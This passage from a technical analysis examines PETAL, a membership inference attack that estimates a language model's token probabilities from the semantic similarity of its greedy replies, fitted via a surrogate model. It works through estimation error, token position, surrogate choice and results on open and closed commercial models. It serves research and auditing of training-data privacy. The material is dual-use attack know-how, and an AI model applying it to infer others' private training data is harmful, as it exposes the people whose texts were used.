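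An attacker might replace every similarity below some small positive number with that number. The choice of this minimum matters because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. With the coefficients for Pythia-2.8B, a minimum of 0.01 gives an estimated log-probability of −17.6, and a minimum of 0.001 gives −26.1. In a text with 31 scored tokens, a single unrelated prediction would lower the mean log-probability by 0.27 more with a minimum of 0.001 than with 0.01, making the estimated perplexity about 31% higher.

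The attacker could also leave out these positions, but they are where the prediction was furthest from the text, and improbable tokens affect perplexity most. Adding a constant to every similarity would also avoid the problem, but the attacker would then have to fit a new line. Replications that handle negative cosines differently could therefore report different perplexities, even with the same replies and surrogate.

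### What the surrogate contributes

If the attacker fits a separate line to each text, as the printed algorithm does, the surrogate has a large influence on the final score. He and colleagues do not derive this, but it follows directly from the least-squares formulas. Let $\bar s_S$ and $\bar s_T$ be the surrogate's and the target's average similarities on the text, and $\bar\ell_S$ the surrogate's mean log-probability. The estimated mean log-probability for the target is $\beta\bar s_T+\alpha$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\bar\ell_S-\beta\bar s_S$ gives

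$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\tilde p_i=\bar\ell_S+\beta\,(\bar s_T-\bar s_S)$$

The attacker starts with the surrogate's own score for the text, then adjusts it according to whether the target's predictions were closer to the text than the surrogate's. If both models have the same average similarity, the target's estimated perplexity equals the surrogate's actual perplexity. This holds whether or not the attacker takes the logarithm of the similarity first, as long as they do the same for both models.

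If the attacker instead fits one line to many texts, the slope and intercept are the same for every text, and the estimated mean is $\beta\bar s_T+\alpha$. As long as the slope is positive, a text with a higher average similarity gets a higher estimate. Changing the surrogate then changes the estimated perplexities but not the order of the texts, so the AUC and the TPR at a given FPR stay the same.

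The following example compares the two approaches using invented numbers. It takes the log of each similarity and uses a slope of 4 throughout. The shared line has an intercept of −0.6.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's mean log-probability | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Surrogate's mean log similarity | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Target's mean log similarity | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Estimated mean log-probability, separate lines | −2.5 | −2.7 |
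| Estimated mean log-probability, shared line | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The two texts tie with a shared line, because the target's predictions were equally close to both. If separate lines are used, text A looks more like a member only because the surrogate predicted it better. This seems backwards, since the target did better than the surrogate only on text B, which would be a reason to suspect that B was in its training data.

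The reference attack subtracts the target's perplexity from a second model's, so a text looks less like a member if the second model also assigns it low perplexity. By contrast, PETAL with separate lines makes such a text look more like a member.

This could inflate PETAL's results on WikiMIA. He et al. also ran the reference attack on WikiMIA, with GPT-2 xl as the second model, and got an AUC of 0.50 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.40 on LLaMA2-13B. Plain perplexity reached 0.64 and 0.58 on the same models. The most likely explanation for the AUC below 0.5 is that GPT-2 xl itself has lower perplexity on the members, even though its training data excluded Wikipedia. WikiMIA's members describe earlier events than its non-members, and older events may be easier for an old model to predict.

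With a separate line for each text, PETAL could therefore identify some members from the surrogate's perplexity alone, without gaining any information about the target. This could happen even with a surrogate that wasn't trained on the texts. Comparing PETAL's AUC of 0.64 with the AUC of GPT-2 xl's perplexity on the same texts would test for it. The main comparison of attacks in He et al. does not include this baseline.

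Fitting the line to a single short text makes its slope noisy, but this noise is likely to matter much less than the surrogate's own score for the text. He et al. report an average correlation of 0.765 between similarity and log-probability. With about 45 pairs, the usual formula gives the slope a standard error of about 13%. The slope only multiplies the difference between the two models' average similarities. If that difference is 0.1 on the log scale and the slope is 3.68, a 13% error shifts the estimated mean by about 0.05.

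### One line per text or one for all

The printed algorithm suggests that each text gets its own line, since it takes a single text as input and fits the line only to that text's pairs. He and colleagues also took care to choose a surrogate that had not been trained on Wikipedia. This would hardly have been necessary with a shared line, because the surrogate could not have affected the order of the texts.

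They also report that the AUC varies by no more than 0.06 between combinations of target and surrogate, and suggest that future work could use the surrogate to improve the attack. If the AUC for a given target changes with the surrogate, the line can't be both shared and positively sloped. But the 0.06 variation alone doesn't prove that the surrogate affects the AUC. With GPT-2 xl as the surrogate, the AUC ranges from 0.58 to 0.64 across the four targets, so differences between targets could account for all of the variation.

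However, He and colleagues publish only one slope and one intercept for each model, which could come from a single fit to all the texts or from averaging many separate fits. The summary of PETAL in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* describes a mapping that the attacker learns on the surrogate and applies to the target, which suggests a shared line but doesn't specify one. Separate lines are more likely overall, but only the code can confirm this.

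He and colleagues believe PETAL works mainly because its surrogate aligns the similarity scores with the real probabilities. Similarities cover a much narrower range than probabilities, so an improbable token gets a score that is too high, which they think could hurt the attack. But applying the same linear function to every score can't improve the ranking of texts by their average score. Taking the logarithm of the similarity can change the ranking, because it penalises very low similarities more heavily, but this doesn't require a surrogate.

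He and colleagues list the need for a surrogate as a limitation, because a second language model takes extra computing power, and they leave a version without one to future work. If a shared line works as well as separate ones, membership inference already doesn't need a surrogate, because the attacker can rank texts by their average similarity or average log similarity. Similarly, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, the label-only variant of In-Context Probing, an attack on fine-tuned models, uses semantic similarity directly in place of the log-likelihood. However, an outsider who wants the target's actual perplexity still needs a model with visible probabilities to convert the similarity scores.

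### A conversion without a surrogate

Niu and colleagues convert similarity into probability with a fixed formula, called a kernel:

$$K(t,\hat t)=\exp\left(\frac{\cos(e(t),e(\hat t))-1}{\tau}\right)$$

The attacker asks for the next word several times, applies the formula to each reply and averages the results. The attacker then adds a tiny constant, so that the value is never zero, and takes the logarithm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the value falls as the words become less similar.

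If there is only one reply and we ignore the tiny constant, the logarithm of the kernel is $(\cos-1)/\tau$. This is linear in the similarity itself, not its logarithm, as in PETAL's printed formula, with slope $1/\tau$ and intercept $-1/\tau$. For $\tau=0.2$, which gave close to the best AUC in Niu and colleagues' tests, the slope is 5 and the intercept is −5. Similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 then give log-probabilities of 0, −2 and −3.5. The estimated probability can't exceed 1, because the log-probability is 0 at the maximum similarity of 1. Negative cosines need no special rule, and a similarity of −0.2 gives a log-probability of −6.

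In the same tests, very small values of $\tau$ weakened the attack, especially on the longest texts. At those values, the kernel counts almost only exact matches, so similar words add little. Raising $\tau$ to 0.5 also reduced the AUC slightly, probably because unrelated words then get too much credit.

Using Pythia-6.9B and 100 replies per word, Niu and colleagues found that the kernel raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021 over averages of the raw similarity, depending on the length of the text. The gain rose to about 0.04 when they also placed known members and non-members in front of each prefix.

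They present their estimate as statistically sounder than earlier text-only methods, among which they include PETAL. This claim is justified for exact matching, because the share of replies that match the true word approaches its real probability as the number of replies grows. The kernel estimate lacks this guarantee, because similar words add to it no matter how many replies the attacker collects. If the target outputs "noon" with probability 0.2 and "seven" otherwise, and the two words have a similarity of 0.6, the average approaches 0.31 instead of 0.2. The size of this error depends on $\tau$, which the attacker can tune for membership inference on texts whose membership is known. To tune it for accurate probabilities, the attacker would again need a model whose probabilities are visible.

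## How accurate the estimates are, and how error depends on token position

He and colleagues publish one direct measurement of how closely semantic similarity follows probability. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two on a log scale for every text in WikiMIA, and the average was 0.765. They don't say which model the correlation comes from. They also show scatter plots for two randomly chosen texts, in which probability clearly rises with similarity.

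They don't report the typical error in log units, the rank correlation, or the error by token position. Niu and colleagues also judge their estimates only by AUC and TPR. Both groups ran attacks with the real probabilities of open models, so they could have compared their estimates with those probabilities token by token.

### What a correlation of 0.765 means

The squared Pearson correlation is 0.585, so a straight line explains about 59% of the variance in log-probability within a text.

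Turning this into a typical error requires the spread of the log-probabilities, which He and colleagues don't give. If their standard deviation within a text is 2.5, the standard deviation of the errors is

$$2.5\times\sqrt{1-0.585}\approx 1.6$$

An error of 1.6 in a log-probability means the probability is off by a factor of about five. A token with a real probability of 0.1 could easily get an estimate of 0.02 or 0.5. The typical error would be 1.3 if the spread were 2 instead of 2.5, and 1.9 if it were 3.

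Correlation doesn't measure bias. Suppose three tokens have log-probabilities of −1, −3 and −5, and the attacker estimates −0.5, −1 and −1.5. The correlation is 1, but the real perplexity is 20.1 and the estimated one is 2.7. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.765 can't show whether the surrogate's line fits the target, because any line with a positive slope would give the same correlation.

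The correlation also compares tokens within one text, whereas perplexity is used to compare texts. If a model has seen text A in training but not text B, every token in A might be one log unit more probable than a token in B with the same similarity. The correlation could be 0.765 in both texts, and the attacker would still miss this difference.

He et al. also report a p-value below 0.001, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. But this is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because in a text of 45 tokens, a correlation of about 0.47 would give a p-value that low.

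Exact matches could account for most of the correlation. Suppose the model predicts 40% of the tokens correctly, and these have a mean log-probability of −0.6 (standard deviation 0.6), while the other 60% have a mean of −4.6 (standard deviation 2). These numbers are invented, but they give a realistic perplexity of 20. An attacker who recorded only whether each prediction was right would then get a correlation of 0.78. The published correlation could therefore arise even if similarity adds almost nothing when the prediction is wrong. The correlation for wrong predictions alone would settle this, but He and colleagues don't report it.

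### Where the errors on single tokens come from

With the coefficients for Pythia-2.8B and logged similarities, every exact match gets an estimated log probability of −0.65. This is 0.64 too low if the token's true probability was 0.99, and 0.96 too high if it was 0.2.

When the prediction is wrong, the estimate depends only on the predicted token and the actual token, not on the text before them. Suppose again that "seven" and "noon" have a similarity of 0.6, so "noon" gets an estimated probability of 0.08 whenever the model predicts "seven". After "The ferry left at", where the real probability was 0.2, this is a reasonable guess. After "The shop closes at half past", the model may also predict "seven", but "noon" is nearly impossible. If its real probability there is 0.00001, the estimate is 8,000 times the real value.

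The embedding model also adds errors, because a near-synonym and an unrelated word can have similar cosine scores with the same word. If "midday" and "Monday" both had a similarity of 0.5 to "noon", the attacker would give them the same probability.

These errors matter most at low similarities if the attacker takes logarithms. Raising the similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 then adds 0.43 to the estimated log-probability, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 2.55, even though the second difference is probably mostly noise because both values indicate unrelated words. In the formula as printed, either step adds 0.37.

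Least squares also pulls the estimates towards the average. If the relation is roughly linear, an estimate is on average only 59% as far from the text's mean as the true value. In a text with a mean log-probability of −3, a token at −8 gets an average estimate of about −5.9, which makes it look about eight times as probable as it is. A token near 0 gets about −1.2. These errors have opposite signs and largely cancel out in the mean. They do more harm to a method like Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least probable tokens, because nearly all of those estimates would be too high.

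### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The estimated perplexity depends on the mean of the estimates, which can be much more accurate than any one of them. Suppose the error at each position is the sum of a bias $b$, which is the same everywhere, and a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent from one position to the next. Over n tokens, the typical size of the error in the mean is

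$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

The table uses the assumed value of 1.6 for σ.

| Tokens scored | Random error of the mean | As a factor in perplexity | Total error with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

If the estimates are unbiased, a 32-token text with a true perplexity of 20 will typically get an estimate between 15 and 27. Using four times as many tokens halves the random error but does not reduce any bias.

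An attacker can't detect the bias by looking at the surrogate, because least squares makes the errors average exactly zero on the data used to fit the line. Any bias appears only when the attacker applies the line to the target. If the bias is the same for every text, the perplexities are wrong but their order doesn't change, which is enough for membership inference. Bias is more harmful when it varies between texts. For example, a text full of unusual names might get probability estimates that are consistently too high, and the attacker could mistake it for a member even if the text is long.

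Errors within a text are also unlikely to be fully independent. If a rare name appears five times, the estimate may be wrong in the same direction each time. If any two errors in a text have a correlation of 0.05, then even without a bias, the error of the mean is 0.45 over 32 tokens and 0.37 over 256, and it never falls below 0.36 however long the text is. The table therefore probably understates the error for long texts.

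An AUC close to that of the perplexity attack is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because errors of this size can have little effect on the AUC. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, the perplexity attack's AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation between the two groups. Suppose the mean log-probability varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the gap is 0.25. Adding a random error of 0.28 to each text's mean log-probability lowers the AUC only from 0.64 to 0.62, even though a typical perplexity would be wrong by a third.

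### Why some positions should be harder

The model has little context at the start of a text. After "The", thousands of words are possible and none is very likely. *PDR* (2026), which proposes weighting tokens by their position, describes the opening of a text as a region of high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability widely over possible next tokens.

PETAL assumes that the predicted token was fairly probable, and this assumption is weakest where entropy is high. In an extreme case, the model divides its probability almost evenly among 1,000 tokens. Each has a probability of about 0.001, and tiny differences decide which one greedy search returns. If the true token has a similarity of 0.6 to the returned token, the attacker estimates its probability as 0.08, which is 80 times too high. With a similarity of 0.1, the estimate is 0.00011, which is nine times too low. Similarity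 is therefore useless at this position, because the real probability is about 0.001 in both cases.

Word fragments cause other errors. Suppose the tokenizer splits "yesterday" into "yester" and "day". After "yester", the model's probability for "day" is close to 1, so the real log-probability is close to 0, but the attacker assigns the usual −0.65. The first fragment is harder to estimate because, if the model predicts "on" and the text has "yester", the embedding model has to compare a preposition with half a word. Rare names often consist of several fragments, so these errors are likely to cluster.

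Names, numbers and the openings of sentences are hard to predict anywhere in a text, so position is only a rough guide to uncertainty. The errors are probably large over the first few tokens and lower after that, with peaks at words that are hard to predict.

The error at each token position would be easy to measure on an open model by subtracting the real log-probability from the estimate across many texts. The mean difference would show the bias at that position, and the spread of the differences would show the random error. He et al. varied the position and number of tokens they scored, but they measured how well the attack worked, not how far the estimates were from the real values.

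### Scoring only the last part of a text

In one test on Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues scored only the last quarter, half or three quarters of each text, but still gave the model all the text before each scored token. If the first tokens mostly added noise, leaving them out of the score should have improved the attack.

The table compares their AUCs with a prediction that ignores position. Under this prediction, every token contributes the same amount of independent evidence, so the gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

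| Part scored | WikiMIA: AUC | WikiMIA: predicted AUC | MIMIR: AUC | MIMIR: predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 25% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Last 50% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Last 75% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.64 | – | 0.67 | – |

On WikiMIA, the number of tokens alone explains the decline almost perfectly. The results give no sign that early tokens are more or less useful for the attack than later ones. Their estimates could still differ in accuracy, because early tokens could have larger errors but also a stronger membership signal that offsets them.

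On MIMIR, the AUC falls more slowly than predicted, and leaving out the first quarter of the tokens does not lower it. Later tokens may be more useful there. But the MIMIR figures are averages over seven kinds of text, and in some of them, such as code, members and non-members may differ so consistently that a few tokens are enough to distinguish them almost as well as the whole text.

Comparing scores for the first and last halves of each text would separate the effect of token position from the effect of the number of tokens. He et al. report results only for the last part.

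They also claim that scoring fewer tokens doesn't necessarily lower the TPR at 1% FPR, because this metric depends more on outlying tokens than on the average. Their figures offer little support for this. From the full text to the last quarter, the TPR fell from 4.9% to 2.1% on WikiMIA and from 14.4% to 10.0% on MIMIR. It rose only once as fewer tokens were scored, from 11.5% for the last three quarters of the text to 12.2% for the last half, on MIMIR.

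Niu and colleagues varied the share of each text they used from 10% to 90%. The AUC rose with the share for their own attack and for both versions of SimMIA they tested. This fits the idea that more tokens help, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of their position.

### Longer texts

He et al. also compared texts of 64, 128 and 256 words. Nearly every attack improved with length, including those that use real probabilities. They attribute this to longer texts containing more memorised tokens. Better averaging of estimation errors can't be the main reason, because attacks that use real probabilities have no such errors.

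Niu and colleagues reran PETAL on WikiMIA texts of three lengths, alongside an attack that uses the real log-probabilities. The AUCs below are averages over four open models.

| Length in words | Texts in WikiMIA | PETAL | Real log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 776 | 0.638 | 0.650 |
| 64 | 542 | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| 128 | 250 | 0.665 | 0.671 |

Both attacks got slightly worse from 32 to 64 words and then better at 128. The dip also occurs with real probabilities, so the estimates can't be the cause. The dip may reflect which texts are in each set. With 250 texts, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.035, so the rise from 64 to 128 words could also be partly chance.

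If PETAL trailed the other attack because of independent random errors, the gap should shrink as texts get longer. The average gap is too small to show a trend. On LLaMA-13B, where the gap is largest, PETAL trailed by 0.042 at 32 words, 0.014 at 64 and 0.046 at 128. A bias that varies between texts would leave a gap at 128 words, but results from one model and so few texts can't establish that this is the cause.

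### A hundred thousand random weightings

He and colleagues suspected that the relation between similarity and probability might depend on a token's position. If so, replacing the plain average with a weighted one could improve the attack:

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\log\tilde p_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

They drew 100,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights in each set were positive and added up to one, and checked how many sets raised the AUC on WikiMIA.

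| Gain in AUC | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA2-13B | Falcon-7B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.01 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| At least 0.02 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| At least 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No set of weights beat the plain average on all four models, but this is weak evidence against an effect of position. If gains of at least 0.01 were independent across the models, a set would achieve all four with a probability of 0.053 × 0.037 × 0.077 × 0.042, or about six in a million. The expected number of such sets among 100,000 would then be 0.6, so finding none is unsurprising.

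Random weights also make the average noisier, because they are unequal and a few tokens dominate it. He and colleagues don't specify which version of the Dirichlet distribution they used. With the flat version, which treats all possible sets of weights as equally likely, the average over 45 tokens is typically as noisy as a plain average over 23. Scoring only half of the tokens lowered AUC on WikiMIA by 0.03, so a typical random set would have to make up a loss of about that size to show any gain.

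The most plausible pattern is a smooth one, such as weights that rise or fall steadily from the first token to the last. Random draws over 45 positions will almost never produce such a pattern, so testing a few smooth patterns would be more informative than testing 100,000 random ones. The experiment still shows that an attacker is unlikely to find good weights by guessing, and He and colleagues point out that someone attacking a closed model has no membership labels to help choose them.

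### Early tokens may carry more of the signal

Some attacks that have access to real probabilities use weights that vary smoothly with position and are largest for the early tokens, where the estimates should be worst. *PDR* argues that the signal of memorisation is strongest at the beginning of a text and generally fades with position. Near the start, there is hardly any context from which to predict a word, so if the model is confident about it, memorisation is the likelier explanation. PDR gives early tokens more weight in existing scores such as perplexity and Min-K% Prob.

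*Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes a score based on the same idea, devised by language-model agents. At each position in the second part of a text, the score compares the log-probability of the true token with those of the five most probable alternatives. It gives exponentially less weight to later positions, on the grounds that memorisation is strongest in the first few tokens. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) includes an AI-written paper reporting that a similar change improved the AUC of a variant of Min-K% Prob by 0.006 to 0.016. The AI-written paper attributes most of the gain to weights that decrease steadily with position. This is weak evidence because the gain is small and an AI system wrote the paper.

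If these claims are right, PETAL gives no extra weight to correct predictions made from little context, though these are valuable clues. If a model given only "The" returns "ferry", and the text does continue with "ferry", that would be strong evidence of memorisation. PETAL assigns it a log-probability of −0.65, the same as for a correct "day" after "yester". An attacker could give early tokens more weight, but this would also give more weight to early misses, where similarity is least reliable.

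### Hard tokens and the limits of a greedy reply

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, looked for signs that a text was used in fine-tuning by examining hard-to-predict tokens, wherever they occurred. They fine-tuned three small models and attacked them using real probabilities. They took the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probabilities and counted how many were more probable than under the original model. In one pair of clinical notes, about 91% of these tokens had gained probability in the note used for fine-tuning, compared with 70% in the other note.

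On synthetic clinical notes, this attack reached an AUC of 0.735 on LLaMA-3.2-1B, compared with 0.633 for the plain loss and 0.675 for an attack that compares the two models over the whole text. The whole-text comparison did better on film reviews, with an AUC of 0.959 compared with 0.923 for this attack. Jawad and colleagues think this is because short, formulaic reviews become more probable throughout, so picking out the hard tokens helps little.

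*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fine-tuned models. The tokens a fine-tuned model predicts correctly were usually probable before fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning on a text raises the true token's probability even at positions where the model still predicts a different token.

PETAL can't detect that kind of change when the service uses greedy search, because training then affects its estimate only if it changes the model's first choice. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of "noon" from 0.01 to 0.1, while "seven" remains the most likely token at 0.4. The log-probability of "noon" has risen by 2.3, but the service still returns "seven", so the similarity and the estimate stay the same.

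This blind spot may matter less for pre-trained models. He and colleagues ran Min-K% Prob with real probabilities on the least probable 20% of tokens. It beat perplexity on Pythia-6.9B (0.66 against 0.64) and OPT-6.7B (0.62 against 0.61), but did worse on LLaMA2-13B (0.53 against 0.58) and Falcon-7B (0.57 against 0.60). On the last two models, the more probable tokens must have contributed to the signal.

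PETAL also did well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned, where the blind spot should do the most harm. Its AUC was 0.87 on one and 0.74 on the other, within 0.01 of the perplexity attack's AUC both times. Fine-tuning may have changed enough of the models' most likely tokens for PETAL to detect the members. An attack on the hard tokens of these two models, using real probabilities, would show how much PETAL missed.

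Some uses need accurate values for single tokens or short passages. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, treat a text of k tokens as k−1 separate predictions and give each its own membership score. They argue that averaging over the text hides what matters for privacy, because the sensitive information is usually in a few tokens, such as a phone number. In their tests, most of the memorised tokens in the two texts with the highest average scores were not private. An auditor couldn't reliably score single tokens this way with PETAL if its typical estimate for one token is wrong by a factor of five.

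In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues base their attack on how perplexity changes through a text, and report that memorisation depends on context. A rare name, for example, is hard to predict when it first appears but easy the third time, even for a model that was not trained on the text. Tracking these changes requires a reliable perplexity for each short stretch. If each token's estimated log-probability has a random error of 1.6 nats, the mean over eight tokens is uncertain by 0.57 nats, so the perplexity of the stretch would typically be wrong by a factor of almost 1.8.

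## How the error changes across target models, surrogate models and kinds of text

An attacker fits the line on one model and applies it to another, so some of the error depends on how much the relation between similarity and probability differs between the two. He and colleagues picked four open models with different training data, architectures and release dates, and fitted a line to each on the WikiMIA texts. The slopes are 3.83 for OpenAI's GPT-2 xl, 3.68 for Pythia-2.8B, 3.66 for Microsoft's phi-2 and 3.47 for Google's gemma-2-2B. The table shows the log-probabilities that three of these lines give for the same similarities, assuming the attacker takes the logarithm of the similarity first.

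| Model | Slope | Intercept (exact match) | Similarity 0.6 | Similarity 0.3 | Similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.68 | −0.65 | −2.53 | −5.08 | −9.12 |
| phi-2 | 3.66 | −0.57 | −2.44 | −4.98 | −9.00 |
| gemma-2-2B | 3.47 | −0.60 | −2.37 | −4.78 | −8.59 |

Replacing Pythia's line with gemma's raises the estimated log-probability by 0.05 for an exact match, by 0.30 at a similarity of 0.3 and by 0.53 at 0.1, which multiplies the estimated probability by 1.05, 1.35 and 1.7. If the attacker uses the similarity itself instead of its logarithm, the two lines differ by at most 0.16 for similarities between 0 and 1.

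A shift of 0.3 is small compared with the random error on a single token, which was about 1.6 under the assumptions used above. But the swap moves every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over tokens does not remove the shift. If a text's log similarities average −0.64, its estimated perplexity is about 20 with Pythia's line and 17 with gemma's. That is a shift of 0.18 in the mean log-probability, which is more than the random error expected for a text of 128 tokens.

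He et al. conclude that the relation depends little on the particular model. Their figures support this on encyclopedia text, but only for four pre-trained models with fewer than three billion parameters each. The intercept probably depends on how confident a model is, because it is roughly the average log-probability of a correctly predicted token. A larger model that is more confident in its correct predictions should have an intercept closer to 0, so a line fitted to a small surrogate would underestimate the probabilities of those tokens. Fitting lines to the smallest and largest Pythia models would show the size of this effect.

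### Swapping the surrogate

He et al. also ran the whole attack with various target-surrogate pairs, and the AUC varied by at most 0.06. They take this as evidence that PETAL is robust and works because of the similarity scores themselves. A range of 0.06 isn't negligible when the AUC on Pythia-6.9B is only 0.14 above chance, but differences between the targets could account for all of it.

The AUC depends only on the order of the texts, so even a perfectly stable AUC would not show that the estimates are stable. Suppose two texts have average log similarities of −0.6 and −0.7. Pythia's line gives them perplexities of 17.4 and 25.2. A line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 puts them in the same order but gives perplexities of 1.8 and 2.0, which are implausibly low for ordinary prose.

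With a separate line for each text, the AUC can change with the surrogate. It may change little if the surrogates predict the same texts well, which is likely for models trained on similar English text. The AUC would then be stable because the surrogates' predictions are similar to each other, whether or not they are similar to the target's.

A better test would use an open target such as Pythia-6.9B. The attacker would estimate each text's perplexity with each of the four surrogates and compare the estimates with the real perplexity. The target's predicted tokens stay the same, so this requires no new queries. For each surrogate, the average difference between the estimated and real perplexity would show its bias, and the variation in that difference between texts would show how much error would remain after correcting for the bias.

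If the target model is closed, an attacker can at least fit lines on several open models and check how much the resulting estimates differ. A wide range would suggest that the estimates are unreliable, but a narrow range would be weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the target may differ from all the surrogates in the same way.

### Larger targets and other model families

The Pythia models differ in size but share the same training data, so they are useful for testing whether PETAL gets worse as the target grows. He et al. tested four sizes on MIMIR, and Yi and Li later reran PETAL on the same sizes, using versions trained on deduplicated data. The table gives the AUC averaged over MIMIR's seven kinds of text.

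| Size of Pythia | He and colleagues: real probabilities | He and colleagues: PETAL | Yi and Li: real probabilities | Yi and Li: PETAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.722 | 0.665 |
| 1.4B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.735 | 0.679 |
| 2.8B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| 6.9B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.744 | 0.688 |

PETAL scores 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the real probabilities in the original tests and about 0.056 lower in the re-run. Neither gap grows with the size of the target model, although the largest target has 43 times as many parameters as the smallest. A difference in size between surrogate and target therefore seems to have little effect on how well texts are ranked, though it could still bias the perplexities.

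Niu and colleagues list PETAL results for the same tests that match Yi and Li's to the last digit in every case, even for closed models that the provider can update without notice. They are probably the same results, so they shouldn't count as a second re-run.

The re-run also included models from other families. On the 32-word WikiMIA texts, PETAL came within about 0.01 of the real probabilities on OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but the gap was larger on LLaMA-13B. The tokenizer is a possible but doubtful cause. LLaMA's vocabulary is smaller than those of the other three models, which have about 50,000 tokens, so it splits more words into fragments that the embedding model handles badly. But He and colleagues found no gap on LLaMA2-13B, which uses the same tokenizer.

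### Fine-tuned models

The two fine-tuned models on which PETAL did well came from developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. To make the test realistic, He and colleagues chose models they had not trained themselves. LLaMA-Doctor is a version of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on medical conversations, and OPT-History is a version of the much smaller OPT-350M trained on history texts.

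| Model | AUC, real probabilities | AUC, PETAL | TPR at 1% FPR, real probabilities | TPR at 1% FPR, PETAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Doctor | 0.86 | 0.87 | 19.2% | 20.7% |
| OPT-History | 0.75 | 0.74 | 7.8% | 8.9% |

At the strict threshold, PETAL identified slightly more members than the real probabilities did, even though its estimates cannot be more accurate than the real values. Estimation errors can push a few members over the threshold by luck, and a surrogate that has not seen the texts can add information about how difficult they are.

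These results are encouraging for auditing fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning also makes members easier to detect. A developer may train on the same small dataset several times, which leaves a larger difference between members and non-members. An attack's estimates can then have larger errors before its AUC falls.

### Closed models

He et al. tested GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Flash on an updated version of WikiMIA, which uses March 2024 as the dividing date. OpenAI and Google don't disclose the models' training data in detail, so the researchers assumed that both models had trained on Wikipedia because the companies had reported using it for the earlier GPT-3 and PaLM models. PETAL reached an AUC of 0.67 and a TPR of 4.2% at 1% FPR on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and an AUC of 0.61 and a TPR of 2.5% at the same FPR on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

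The PETAL paper suggests that Gemini 1.5 Flash leaked less because of additional safety training. But a lower AUC could also mean that PETAL estimated its probabilities less accurately. Telling these explanations apart would require running an attack with the real probabilities on the same texts, and the services didn't provide enough of those probabilities. Tests on closed models can therefore show that PETAL works to some extent, but not how much its estimation errors weaken the attack.

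Yi and Li reran PETAL on newer models with their own benchmark, WikiMIA-25. Its members describe events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members describe events from March to September 2025. To limit costs, they drew 120 texts from each group. The true positive rates below are for a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members.

| Target | AUC, real probabilities | AUC, PETAL | TPR at 5% FPR, real probabilities | TPR at 5% FPR, PETAL |
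|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.591 | 0.628 | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | hidden | 0.671 | hidden | 23.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | hidden | 0.780 | hidden | 35.4% |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, PETAL's AUC was 0.037 higher than the AUC from the real probabilities. With so few texts, the standard error of each AUC is also about 0.037, so the difference may be due to chance. The surrogate's own score may also have contributed. GPT-2 xl was released in 2019, so it may predict texts about 2015 better than texts about 2025, regardless of what Qwen was trained on.

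GPT-5-Chat has the highest result in the table, but it has no benchmark with real probabilities either. Some of the difference between GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash may reflect how well each model retains information about events from 2015 and 2016.

There is no PETAL result for Claude Haiku 4.5, and results for another attack, SimMIA, suggest caution about any single figure on such a model. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Niu and colleagues got 0.605 on the same model and benchmark. SimMIA places known non-members in front of each prefix, and the choice of these texts affects the result. But when Yi and Li varied them at random on Pythia-6.9B, the standard deviation of the AUC was only about 0.03, so this choice alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.26.

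### How instruction tuning could break the line

He and colleagues fitted their lines only to pre-trained models, but most commercial models are chat models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may change the relation between similarity and probability by concentrating more probability on the most likely token.

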